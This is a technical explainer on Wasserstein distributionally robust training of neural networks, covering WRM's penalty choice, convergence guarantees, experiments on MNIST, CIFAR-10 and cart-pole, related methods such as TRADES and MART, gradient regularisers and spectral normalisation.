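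M is hard to determine for a deep network. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues note that even the Lipschitz constant of a network's output is NP-hard to compute, and that upper bounds for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, reach the order of a million. Bounding M is generally harder. Sinha and colleagues instead check the curvature at the training examples. On MNIST, they found that the surrogate problem was strongly concave for 98 per cent of these examples at the main setting, but failed the curvature check for over 10 per cent when they halved γ.

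A target radius r also limits how large γ should be. Lee and Raginsky show that, for a loss with Lipschitz constant L, the best γ is at most L·r^(1−p). At the best γ, the worst-case loss is at least the ordinary loss plus γr^p, because the robust surrogate is never below the ordinary loss. The worst-case loss is also at most the ordinary loss plus Lr, so γr^p ≤ Lr, and dividing by r^p gives the limit. Lee and Raginsky suggest running WRM on a fine grid of penalties from 0 to that limit. The developer can then keep the model with the lowest value of γr^p plus the average surrogate, which approximates training at a fixed radius.

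For p = 2, the ceiling L/r is below the floor M/2 whenever r is greater than 2L/M. If L is 2 and M is 100, for example, the best penalty for any radius above 0.04 is too low to guarantee a single peak. A penalty above the floor then gives only a loose certificate, so the method is best suited to small shifts.

When the cost is squared distance, the square root of the achieved radius is the root-mean-square displacement. Sinha and colleagues use this number as the fixed limit ε when they compare WRM with pointwise adversarial training. An achieved radius of 0.04 corresponds to a typical displacement of 0.2, about 2 per cent of the average Euclidean length of an MNIST image (9.21). Spread evenly over 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, this displacement changes each pixel by about 0.007, or less than two of the 255 steps on a standard grey scale.

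Mismatched units can cause large errors. If a developer stores pixels as values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, squared distances become 65,025 times as large, so the developer has to divide γ by 65,025 to keep the same adversary.

### Signs of a bad choice

An achieved radius near zero usually means that γ is too high. At the peak, the slope of the loss equals the slope of the penalty, so each point moves by the slope of the loss divided by 2γ. If that slope is at most 10 and γ is 500,000, no point moves more than 0.00001, and WRM is in effect ordinary training. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues criticise the smoothness threshold in general because a penalty large enough to make the search easy can leave the adversary barely able to move the points. A model that is insensitive to its input also has a small achieved radius, so the developer should test it at a lower γ before concluding that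 the penalty is too large.

A collapse in accuracy on unperturbed data suggests that the radius is too large or the cost too permissive. In the extreme case, the learner chooses a model whose output does not depend on its input, like the constant hypothesis f₀ in Lee and Raginsky's example. Some loss of accuracy is normal, though. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, accuracy on clean images was 93.1 per cent with ordinary training and between 89.5 and 91.4 per cent with the robust methods. Under a strong attack with a displacement of 0.5, accuracy fell to 0.2 per cent with ordinary training and to between 44 and 58 per cent with the robust methods.

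If the search around each example fails to converge, the cause is usually a γ below the floor. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues construct a two-dimensional loss with two peaks and run gradient ascent from the points (−1, 1) and (1, −1) with γ = 3. The points end up near (2.17, 1.98) and (−3.96, −2.00), and their squared displacements total about 36.6. Swapping the two destinations would reduce that total to about 28.0 without changing the losses. The ascent therefore incurs more transport cost than necessary, and the resulting average surrogate is too low by at least 12.9, which is enough to invalidate a certificate.

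The same check works on a whole batch. The developer takes the transport cost of the computed moves and subtracts the cost of the lowest-cost plan that leads to the same final points. The difference multiplied by γ is a lower bound on how far the average surrogate falls short of its true value. A difference of zero does not prove that the search succeeded, because an adversary that never moves a point also gives zero.

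## Training on worst-case perturbed examples

Every update to a network's weights changes which perturbations do the most damage, so a developer can't compute the worst-case examples once and reuse them throughout training. WRM, the method of Sinha and colleagues, looks for new ones at each update. Given a penalty γ, it repeats three steps:

1. Draw an example z₀ from the training set (in practice, a small batch of them).
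2. Keep the weights θ fixed and climb the function ℓ(θ; z) − γc(z, z₀) by gradient ascent in z, starting at z₀. Call the end point ẑ.
3. Take one gradient descent step on the weights, using the gradient of the ordinary loss at ẑ.

Step 3 treats ẑ as fixed, although changing the weights would also move the best perturbation. This causes no error if ẑ exactly maximises the loss minus the cost, because a small change in z then leaves that difference unchanged to first order.

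Suppose a model with a single weight θ predicts y as θx and has squared error as its loss. The weight starts at θ = 1, the training example is x = 1, y = 2, and the penalty for perturbing x is γ = 3 times the squared distance it moves. The perturbation that maximises the loss minus the penalty moves x to 0.5. This raises the loss from 1 to 2.25 and incurs a penalty of 3 × 0.25, so the surrogate is 1.5. The gradient for the weight is −1.5 at the perturbed point and −2 at the original one, so WRM raises θ by less than ordinary training would with the same step size. If training continued on this one example, ordinary training would settle at θ = 2, which fits it exactly, and WRM at θ = 1.5. A larger weight would fit the example better but make the prediction more sensitive to x.

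### Why a large enough penalty leaves a single peak

The previous section compared the curvature of the loss with that of the penalty. Written out, the same argument also shows how fast the search converges. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input has Lipschitz constant M. Then for any two points z and z',

ℓ(z') ≤ ℓ(z) + ∇ℓ(z)·(z' − z) + (M/2)‖z' − z‖²

The squared distance from z₀ satisfies an exact identity:

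‖z' − z₀‖² = ‖z − z₀‖² + 2(z − z₀)·(z' − z) + ‖z' − z‖²

Write h(z) for the loss minus γ times the squared distance. Subtracting γ times the second line from the first gives

h(z') ≤ h(z) + ∇h(z)·(z' − z) − (κ/2)‖z' − z‖², where κ = 2γ − M

If κ is positive, h is strongly concave, meaning that it lies below each of its tangent planes by at least a quadratic margin. Where ∇h is zero, the tangent plane is horizontal, so h is lower at every other point. Any such point that the search finds is therefore the global maximum.

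With a step size of 1/(2γ), each ascent step replaces z with z₀ + ∇ℓ(z)/(2γ). Each step shrinks the distance to the peak by a factor of at least 2γ/M. If γ is twice the threshold of M/2, the distance at least halves each time, and 15 steps reduce it more than 30,000-fold. If γ is only 10 per cent above the threshold, up to 24 per cent of the original distance may remain after 15 steps.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

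A search with finitely many steps never quite reaches the peak. Suppose that it always ends within δ of the highest value. For a suitable constant step size, Sinha and colleagues prove that after T updates

average of E‖∇F(θ)‖² ≤ σ√(8BΔ/T) + 2K²δ/κ

Here F is the expected robust surrogate over the distribution the examples are drawn from, Δ is the gap between F's starting value and its lowest value, and σ² is the variance of the gradient from a single example. K is the largest rate at which the loss gradient with respect to the weights changes with the input. B = A + K²/κ bounds how fast ∇F changes with the weights, where A is the corresponding constant for the ordinary loss.

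The first term halves when T quadruples, which is the usual rate for training on a nonconvex loss. The second term doesn't depend on T, so longer training can't remove the error left by an imprecise search. Reducing that error takes little compute, though, because one more ascent step cuts δ roughly fourfold when γ is twice the threshold. Both terms grow without bound as γ falls towards the threshold, because κ goes to zero.

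A small gradient shows only that training has nearly stopped making progress, so the weights may be at a local minimum or a saddle point. If the loss is convex in the weights, as in logistic regression, WRM reaches the global minimum at a rate of 1/√T. For such losses, even when γ is not above the threshold, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that the average surrogate exceeds its minimum by at most the average shortfall of the searches plus a term that shrinks as 1/√T. But nobody knows how large that shortfall is below the threshold.

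### ReLU networks and ELU networks

Most networks of the time used ReLU units, which output max(0, x). The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, so no finite M bounds how fast the slope changes, and no penalty is large enough for the theorem to apply.

A one-dimensional example shows how gradient ascent can miss the worst-case perturbation when the loss has a kink. Let the loss be max(0, x), let γ be 2 and start at x = −0.05. The loss is flat there, so gradient ascent doesn't move and returns a surrogate of 0. But moving to x = 0.2 gives a loss of 0.2 with a penalty of 0.125, so the true surrogate is 0.075. This failure occurs at points on the flat side within 1/(4γ) of the kink, so raising γ shrinks the region but never eliminates it.

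In a deep network the kinks of many units interact. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation inside a box is NP-hard for some ReLU networks. They adapt an earlier encoding of 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of short logical clauses can all be true at once. Anyone with a procedure that always found the worst perturbation could solve any 3-SAT problem with a polynomial number of calls to it. The result concerns the hardest networks, so a particular ReLU network may be easier.

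They recommend smooth units instead, such as sigmoids or exponential linear units (ELUs). An ELU outputs x when x is positive and eˣ − 1 when x is negative. Its slope reaches 1 at zero from both sides and never changes at a rate above 1. If an ELU replaces the ReLU in the example above, the loss minus the cost has a single peak when γ = 2.

Smooth units make the condition possible to meet but don't ensure it, because M also grows with the weights. In the regression example M is 2θ², so γ = 3 is sufficient at θ = 1.5 but too low at θ = 2. The theorem assumes one value of M for all weights. A developer who relies on it must therefore limit the weights during training, for instance with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input.

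### The original experiments

Sinha and colleagues first tested WRM on a problem simple enough to plot. They sampled points from a two-dimensional Gaussian and labelled each by whether it lay inside a circle of radius √2. They removed points between about 1.09 and 1.84 from the centre to leave a gap between the classes. The network had two hidden layers, with four and two units, and γ was 2. They compared WRM with ordinary training and with the fast-gradient method, which moves each input a fixed distance in a single step along the gradient.

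About 70 per cent of the remaining points were in the inner class, so the adversary gains most by pushing inner points outwards, and the best boundary for the worst case lies further out than the middle of the gap. WRM moved the boundary outwards with both ELUs and ReLUs. With ELUs, for which the search was strongly concave on the training data, the boundary was symmetric around the centre. With ReLUs it was lopsided, as were the boundaries from the other two methods.

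The main test used MNIST and a network with three convolutional layers of ELUs followed by a fully connected layer. γ was 0.04 times the mean Euclidean length of an image, or about 0.37, and training used 15 ascent steps. WRM was compared with ordinary training, the fast-gradient method, an iterated version of it, and projected-gradient training. The last three used a distance limit ε matched to the radius WRM achieved.

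Every method reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on clean test images. Under projected-gradient attacks, all the adversarially trained networks did better than the ordinary one. WRM made the fewest errors, including against ∞-norm attacks, which it had not been trained to resist. Its loss was also much flatter around the test images. At the same penalty, the average transport cost of the worst perturbations differed by orders of magnitude between the methods and was lowest for WRM.

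Robust training should produce a flat loss, but a flat loss also makes a network harder to attack by following gradients, even when damaging perturbations exist. All the attacks in these experiments followed gradients, so the results are weaker evidence of robustness than they look.

WRM's advantage over the other methods also became less apparent when Sinha and colleagues halved γ and enlarged the test attacks. They also compared WRM with methods trained for the ∞-norm at this larger budget. WRM still did better on clean images and against imperceptible attacks, but it did worse against large attacks, most clearly in the ∞-norm. They conclude that at large budgets WRM is a heuristic like the other methods.

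In the third experiment, a reinforcement-learning agent balanced a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. After each simulated move, the adversary replaced the next state with a nearby one that gave a lower reward, again with a penalty of γ per unit of transport cost. The agents were then tested on carts with different physics. The table gives the average number of steps before failure over 1,000 trials, each capped at 400 steps.

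| Environment | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

Both agents reached the cap in three easier environments. Of the three experiments, this one is closest to a real change of distribution, since nobody used the agent's gradients to choose the new physics. It did not include another robust method for comparison because the fast-gradient method has no obvious equivalent of ε in this setting.

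WRM took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods of the time.

### How the update differs from projected-gradient training

Like WRM, projected-gradient training perturbs the image z by gradient ascent on the loss, then updates the weights on the perturbed image. If an ascent step takes z more than ε from the original image z₀, projected-gradient training moves it back to the nearest point within that distance. WRM sets no maximum distance, but at each step it subtracts 2γ(z − z₀) from the loss gradient, which pulls z towards z₀ more strongly the further away it is.

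WRM moves sensitive images farther than others, while a projected-gradient adversary typically moves every image by the full ε.

Projected-gradient training has no equivalent of the threshold on γ. Reducing ε shrinks the search region but adds no downward curvature, so the search may still stop at a local maximum that isn't the global one. However, ε sets the exact maximum distance each image can move, which is convenient because most benchmarks define attacks by a fixed ε.

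### Standard methods as special cases

By 2022, the strongest adversarial training methods used losses that WRM could not express. TRADES, for example, adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a term that measures how much the prediction changes when the image is perturbed. MART gives that second term more weight on images that the network classifies with little confidence. Both losses depend on the clean and perturbed versions of an image together, while the adversary in WRM moves a single data point.

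In *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) duplicate the image so that the loss can compare the perturbed image with the clean one and the duality theorem still applies. Each data point becomes a triple (x, x, y). The adversary can move the first copy at the usual cost, but moving the second copy or changing the label has infinite cost.

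The distributional versions of projected-gradient training, TRADES and a slightly modified MART reduce to the standard pointwise methods when the transport cost is infinite for any move beyond ε. Every allowed move then costs at most ε, so the average cost can't exceed ε either. The limit on average cost therefore never constrains the adversary, and its optimal Lagrange multiplier is zero. As a result, the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball of radius ε equals the average pointwise worst-case loss.

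In the practical method, the transport cost rises steeply beyond ε instead of jumping to infinity, so a perturbation can slightly exceed ε if it increases the loss enough. The method also learns γ during training. After each batch, γ falls if the average cost of the perturbations was below ε and rises if it was above. Unlike in WRM, the images therefore affect each other through γ.

The table shows accuracy for a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, before and after the change. AutoAttack is a set of four attacks that is much less likely than a single gradient attack to overstate a model's robustness. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

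| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected-gradient | 86.4 → 86.4 | 42.5 → 44.8 | 39.3 → 41.9 |
| TRADES | 80.8 → 84.4 | 49.1 → 49.9 | 46.7 → 47.8 |
| MART | 81.9 → 80.1 | 48.2 → 49.1 | 44.8 → 48.5 |

All six accuracies under attack rise, some only slightly. The AutoAttack figures come from 1,000 test images, so each has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the smaller gains are weak evidence individually. On a larger network, with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the gains were between 0.5 and 0.9 points.

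The soft limit lets the adversary go further, which may explain part of the improvement, but the way the adversary distributes its moves seems to matter as well. At the end of training, 78 per cent of the pixel changes were slightly over ε. When Bui and colleagues gave ordinary projected-gradient training a correspondingly larger ε, its average accuracy over six attack strengths rose by only 0.75 points, compared with 3.1 for their method.

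The improvement looked far larger on MNIST. When models trained against changes of 0.3 per pixel were tested against changes of 0.375, accuracy was 79 per cent with the new method and 7 per cent with projected-gradient training. These figures come from a single gradient attack, so they may overstate the difference. At 0.5 per pixel, an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey.

Bui and colleagues also retrained WRM, and it did badly. On MNIST, with a larger network than the original, its accuracy was 91.8 per cent on clean images, 27.1 per cent under a projected-gradient attack and 4.5 per cent under AutoAttack. The test was harsh, because changing every pixel by 0.3 moves an image a Euclidean distance of 8.4, which is close to the average Euclidean norm of an MNIST image and far outside the small shifts for which WRM has guarantees. Still, the drop from 27.1 to 4.5 per cent suggests that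 part of WRM's apparent robustness came from uninformative gradients.

On CIFAR-10, their results for different penalties show the trade-off that a developer faces:

| Penalty γ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.9 | 13.7 |
| 1 | 86.7 | 32.6 |
| 0.5 | 83.7 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 71.6 | 45.2 |
| 0.05 | 65.0 | 43.4 |

At γ = 0.1, WRM is slightly more accurate under AutoAttack than projected-gradient training, but its accuracy on clean examples is about 15 points lower. At smaller values of γ, WRM's accuracy falls both under AutoAttack and on clean examples.

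None of the networks in this comparison comes with a certificate. In the method of Bui and colleagues, the learned γ drifts towards zero during training, whatever its starting value. At a penalty that low, the computed surrogate may be well below its true value. The framework shows that standard adversarial training is a form of distributional robustness. The framework also improves accuracy under known attacks, but it doesn't extend WRM's guarantee to stronger adversaries.

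### Training results from 2025 and 2026

*Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (2023) lets the adversary give more weight to the most troublesome examples as well as move them, which improved accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 per cent on CIFAR-100. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) extends TRADES to distributional attacks and uses it to briefly fine-tune existing networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. The networks became more robust to distributional attacks and kept their original robustness to pointwise ones.

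One of the larger recent training comparisons, by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues (September 2026), uses the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) uses ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, but tests attacks on existing models.

The 2026 comparison includes WRM's search at a penalty low enough to give a strong adversary, along with two proposed repairs. The first, multi-start ascent, runs the search for a whole batch, lets each example switch to an end point that another example reached if that gives a higher loss minus cost, and then resumes the search from there. At any positive γ, this comes arbitrarily close to the true worst case with high probability, but the guarantee holds only in the limit of large batches. The second repair trains another network to perturb all the images. This network is designed so that the perturbation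 is the gradient of a convex function, which rules out the wasteful swaps described in the previous section.

| Training method | Clean images | AutoAttack, distance 0.5 | Corrupted images | New test set (CIFAR-10.1) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 0.2 | 81.9 | 87.1 | not given |
| WRM's search | 90.1 | 48.9 | 79.2 | 80.3 | 1,320 |
| Projected-gradient | 90.1 | 50.3 | 79.9 | 80.3 | 659 |
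| Multi-start ascent | 91.4 | 54.5 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 3,612 |
| Convex-gradient network | 91.4 | 57.7 | 82.8 | 82.6 | 4,037 |

Training with WRM's search gave slightly lower accuracy under attack than projected-gradient training and took twice as long. Both repairs gave clearly higher accuracy than WRM's search but took about three times as long. When AutoAttack replaced a projected-gradient attack, the network trained with WRM's search lost 3.6 points and the convex-gradient network lost only 0.4, so uninformative gradients explain little of the convex-gradient network's accuracy under attack.

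The CIFAR-10.1 column gives results on newly collected photographs of the same ten classes, a natural shift rather than an adversarial one. Ordinary training beat every robust method on these photographs by at least 4.5 points, and it also came first on CIFAR-10.2, a similar collection. On artificially corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, the two repairs did slightly better than ordinary training, and WRM's search did worse. Protection against the worst shift within a small Euclidean budget evidently doesn't carry over to every shift that occurs in practice.

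### How training can fail

Training can appear to work even when γ is below the threshold. In the regression example with γ = 3, suppose θ has reached 2 and the model fits its one example exactly. The loss curves upwards faster than the penalty, so the true surrogate is infinite. But the slope at the data point is zero, so gradient ascent stays there and returns a surrogate of 0. Starting from a slightly shifted point would reveal the problem because the search would diverge. In general, if different starting points give different surrogates for the same example, the function being maximised has more than one peak, and even the highest value found may be too low.

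A developer can check the curvature by computing the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at each training example. If the largest eigenvalue is below 2γ, the search is locally concave at that example. Sinha and colleagues found that 98 per cent of the MNIST training images pass this check, which leaves about 1,200 of the 60,000 with no guarantee. If the loss can never exceed 5, for example, the developer can assign each of those images a loss of 5, which adds at most 0.1 to the certificate.

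Images that pass the check can still be a problem, because it measures curvature only at the data points and the search moves away from them. In the earlier ReLU example, the point x = −0.05 passes because the loss has no curvature there, yet a better peak lies at 0.2. Checking curvature along the search path helps but misses peaks that the path never approaches. Only a bound on M over the whole region the adversary can reach rules out such peaks.

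Stopping the search too early also makes the surrogate too small. Signs of this are a slope that is still well above zero at the end point, or a surrogate that rises noticeably when the number of steps goes from 15 to 100. The developer can correct for this using the inequality for h, which requires strong concavity and implies that the true surrogate exceeds the computed one by at most the squared slope divided by 2κ. With κ = 2 and a remaining slope of 0.2, adding 0.01 to the computed surrogate makes the bound valid again.

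Training for too long can also reduce robustness. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) find in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that Wasserstein training suffers from robust overfitting, as pointwise adversarial training does. Accuracy on attacked test images peaks, usually shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, and then declines as training continues. The developer can detect this by attacking a held-out set at intervals, and can then keep the version of the network that performed best.

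Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to sampling error and give the adversary a second allowance for it, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. In their experiments, this reduced overfitting with little extra computation. Their guarantee is much harder to use, because this allowance must exceed the ratio of the number of small balls needed to cover the data space to the number of examples. They estimate that CIFAR-10 has an effective dimension of about 26, at which halving the balls' radius multiplies the number needed by about 67 million.

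## Training with an added regulariser

WRM searches for new worst-case examples at every update, which makes training several times slower. If a formula gave the result of that search, the developer could add it to the ordinary loss as a regulariser, a term that penalises some property of the model, and train in the usual way. An exact formula exists for some linear models. For deep networks, the developer must choose between a penalty that gives a valid but often loose bound and one that gives a good approximation at small radii but no guarantee.

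### Penalising the steepest slope

Let the transport cost be plain distance (p = 1) and let the loss have Lipschitz constant L. Moving an example by a distance t then raises its loss by at most Lt. At a price of γ = L the adversary can't gain from any move, so the robust surrogate of every example equals its ordinary loss. Putting γ = L into the duality theorem gives

worst-case loss ≤ average loss + L·r

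Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, show when this bound is an equality. The loss must keep rising at a rate close to L however far the adversary moves a point. For a linear model with unbounded inputs, every convex loss with a finite Lipschitz constant meets this condition, because a convex function never becomes less steep as it rises. Examples include the hinge and logistic losses, which are standard for classification. If labels are fixed, the penalty is then r times the dual norm of the coefficients.

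The penalty is exact because the adversary can move a tiny share of the data unrealistically far. In a logistic model with one input, a coefficient of 2 and r = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2. If all the data sit at x = 3, well inside the correct side, where the loss is nearly flat, the adversary can raise the average loss by 0.14 by moving 1 per cent of the probability a distance of 10. Moving 0.1 per cent a distance of 100 raises it by 0.194, and moving smaller shares farther brings the rise as close to 0.2 as we like.

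Real inputs have a limited range. If x must stay between −3 and 3, the adversary does best by moving a sixtieth of the probability from one end of that range to the other, and the worst-case loss rises by 0.1. The bound still holds, but it is twice the actual rise.

The formula also depends on which changes the adversary can make. In regression, if the adversary can change the target value y at the same transport cost per unit as the inputs, Gao and colleagues find that the penalty is r times the larger of 1 and the dual norm of the coefficients (for a loss such as absolute error, with L = 1). Shrinking the coefficients below a norm of 1 then gives no further protection, because the adversary can change y instead. In classification with a finite cost for flipping a label, the equality fails. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (Chu,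 Lin and Toh, 2024) uses a weaker form of the Lipschitz condition to give sufficient conditions for equality that cover regression, classification and some measures of risk.

For a network, L is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, including regions far from any data point. The bound can therefore be loose, as Chu illustrates with three activation functions: tanh, four times the sigmoid, and ReLU. All three have a steepest slope of 1, so they have the same bound. Suppose each is used as a loss, with a single data point at zero. At r = 1 the worst-case loss rises by 0.76 for tanh, 0.92 for the scaled sigmoid and 1 for ReLU. At r = 5 the rises are 1.0, 2.0 and 5, while the bound is 5 for all three.

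### Penalising the slope at the data

A small adversary mostly cares about the slope where the data are. Let gᵢ be the dual norm of the loss gradient at example i, taken with respect to the input. Moving that example a short distance tᵢ raises its loss by about gᵢtᵢ. The adversary therefore maximises the average of gᵢtᵢ, subject to the average of the tᵢ^p being at most r^p. Hölder's inequality gives the maximum, and so

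worst-case loss ≈ average loss + r·(average of gᵢ^q)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The penalty is r times the root-mean-square gradient for p = 2, r times the average gradient for the pointwise adversary (p = ∞), and r times the largest gradient at any example for p = 1. These penalties match the increases in the earlier example, which had nine slopes of 1 and one of 10.

Gao and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, the error of this approximation shrinks faster than r as r goes to zero. Developers had already used gradient penalties as a heuristic in adversarial training and in training image generators. The result explains what such a penalty approximates.

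At a positive radius, the approximation can be too low. In the quadratic example with m = 1 and r = 0.2, the gradient is 2z and its root-mean-square is 2, so the formula gives 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.40, but the true worst-case loss is 1.44. As Chu points out, the gradient form is not an upper bound, so a developer would be wrong to report 1.40 as a certificate.

A correction for curvature can make it one. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, shows that for p = 2 the error is at most M·r², where M is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. For the upper bound alone, half of that is enough, because the loss at distance t is at most ℓ + gt + (M/2)t². This gives

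worst-case loss ≤ average loss + r·(root-mean-square gradient) + (M/2)·r²

In the quadratic example, M is 2, the correction is 0.04, and the bound equals the true value. For a network, M is hard to find, and both the correction and the lowest safe penalty in WRM depend on it. If M is 100, the correction is 0.08 at r = 0.04 but 2 at r = 0.2.

The gradient form also approximates WRM. With a fixed penalty of γ times the squared distance, the adversary gains gt − γt² by moving an example a distance t, where g is the size of the loss gradient at that example. The maximum gain is g²/(4γ), so to first order WRM adds the average squared gradient divided by 4γ to the loss. In the quadratic example with γ = 6, this approximation gives 1.17, compared with a true average surrogate of 1.20.

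The penalty can miss nearby increases in the loss. It is zero at the flat point beside the kink in the earlier ReLU example, where gradient ascent also failed. Training makes this more of a concern because the penalty favours flattening the loss at the training points, but not necessarily around them.

### Linear regression, where both can be solved exactly

With squared error and a linear model, we can compare minimax training and regularisation without any approximation. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, do this for every order p from 2 to infinity. (Below 2 the worst-case loss is infinite.) The adversary can change the inputs but not y. Writing eᵢ for the size of the prediction error on example i and ‖β‖* for the dual norm of the coefficients, they prove that

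worst-case loss = the highest average of (eᵢ + tᵢ‖β‖*)², over all distances tᵢ whose p-th powers average at most r^p

At p = ∞ every tᵢ equals r, and the formula is that of ordinary adversarial training. At p = 2 it simplifies to

worst-case loss = (root-mean-square error + r‖β‖*)²

Minimising the square of a non-negative quantity is the same as minimising the quantity itself, so at p = 2 minimax training is exactly regularised regression, at any radius. If the ∞-norm measures changes to the inputs, ‖β‖* is the sum of the absolute coefficients and the method is the square-root Lasso, which statisticians use to select a few relevant variables out of many. The value of 1.44 in the quadratic example is the case with an error of 1, a coefficient norm of 1 and r = 0.2.

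For the pointwise adversary, expanding the square gives the mean squared error, plus 2r‖β‖* times the mean absolute error, plus r²‖β‖*². The penalty on large coefficients therefore depends on how well the model fits. This flaw is worse with the first-order penalty, which keeps the middle term but drops r²‖β‖*². A model that fits its training data perfectly has zero mean absolute error, so its gradient penalty is zero however large its coefficients are.

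For the single example from the previous section, x = 1 and y = 2, the worst-case loss of a weight θ is (|2 − θ| + r|θ|)². When r is below 1, the best choice is θ = 2, which fits the example exactly. When r is above 1, the best choice is θ = 0. At r = 1.5, the worst-case loss is 4 at θ = 0 and 9 at θ = 2. Training with the gradient penalty selects θ = 2 whether r is below or above 1, because the loss on the original example and the penalty are both zero there.

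At exactly r = 1, every θ between 0 and 2 has a worst-case loss of 4. In this example, WRM with γ = 3 settled at θ = 1.5, where its achieved radius is 1. Fixing the penalty γ selected a compromise that minimax training would never choose at any fixed radius other than 1.

Stefansson and colleagues find the same two extremes in general. Above a threshold radius, which they compute from the data, the best coefficients are all zero. When there are more coefficients than examples and the examples' input vectors are linearly independent, there is also a lower threshold. Below it, the robust solution fits the training data perfectly, including the noise, and has the smallest dual norm of any perfect fit. That threshold is the same for every p above 2 and at least as high for p = 2. At small enough radii, adversarial training, the square-root Lasso and the methods in between therefore have a common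 solution. Their solutions can differ at intermediate radii, where it matters that the adversary can divide its budget unevenly.

But the choice of p seems to matter little for prediction. For Gaussian noise and bounded inputs, a radius proportional to √(log d / n), where d is the number of coefficients, provably makes the average squared error in the fitted values fall at least as fast as 1/√n for every p in the range. The error falls as 1/n if only a few coefficients matter and the inputs are not too strongly correlated. The developer can set this radius without knowing the noise level, which is needed to set the penalty in the ordinary Lasso. In simulations with p equal to 2, 3, 6 and infinity, the errors fell at the predicted rates. These results apply to linear models with squared error, and nothing comparable exists for deep networks.

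### Computing the penalties for a network

A gradient penalty requires double backpropagation. The first backward pass computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, as in an adversarial attack. The program then calculates the norm of that gradient and runs a second backward pass through the whole calculation to find how the norm changes with each weight. The weight update combines this result with the gradient of the ordinary loss. An update takes perhaps two or three times as much computation as an ordinary one, while WRM with 15 ascent steps needs 15 extra gradient computations.

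L cannot be determined from a sample of points, because the steepest slope may lie elsewhere. The usual method is to bound each layer separately. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and applies an activation function. The spectral norm of W is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, and common activations such as ReLU, ELU and tanh never increase distances. The product of the spectral norms is therefore a Lipschitz bound for the network, and multiplying it by the Lipschitz constant of the loss (√2 for the usual cross-entropy loss) gives a valid L.

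The bound is loose when successive layers stretch different directions. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, together they leave the input unchanged, but the product of their norms is 4. This gap can compound with each layer, which is why Lipschitz bounds for deep networks become so large.

Spectral normalisation limits the product of the layers' norms by capping each norm at a chosen value β. The program estimates the norm σ of a layer's weight matrix W by power iteration. It starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescaling each time, until the vector points in the direction that W stretches most. Weights change little between updates, so one iteration per update is enough if the program reuses the vector from the previous update. If σ exceeds β, the program then divides W by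 σ/β. Otherwise it leaves W unchanged.

The norm of a convolutional layer can be much larger than the norm of its kernel, because the kernel slides across the image and each pixel affects several outputs. For example, the one-dimensional kernel (1, 1, 1) has a norm of √3, or about 1.7, but it triples every value of a long constant signal. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, compute the layer's norm by running power iteration with the convolution itself and its transpose, which works for any stride or padding. They compared this with an earlier method that normalises only the kernels. With the earlier method and a cap of 1.6, the two convolutional layers in their AlexNet had true norms of 7.72 and 7.45. Accuracy on attacked validation images was 55 per cent with the earlier method and 60 per cent with theirs.

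For a certificate, the developer should run power iteration to convergence after training and add a small margin. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early makes L too small.

### Spectral normalisation combined with WRM

Capping the layers' spectral norms can also help with WRM, which needs a bound on M. For smooth activations such as ELUs, Farnia and colleagues bound M using only these norms. If a network has d layers, each with a spectral norm of at most 1, and the slope of the loss and the rate at which that slope changes are also at most 1, then M is at most d.

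They tested the combination on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Across 42 combinations of dataset, network and training method, they chose β from four to six candidates using 500 validation images and used no other regularisation. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for WRM as the percentage of WRM-perturbed images classified correctly.

| Network | Training images, before → after | Test images, before → after |
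|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100 → 76 | 61 → 65 |
| AlexNet with ELUs | 100 → 100 | 60 → 60 |
| Inception | 100 → 100 | 66 → 67 |
| ResNet | 100 → 100 | 63 → 66 |
| One hidden layer | 60 → 62 | 41 → 50 |
| Two hidden layers | 87 → 73 | 35 → 52 |

The gains on MNIST and SVHN were between zero and two points. On CIFAR-10 the small networks gained the most, and the ELU version of AlexNet, whose smooth activations suit the theory better than ReLUs, gained nothing.

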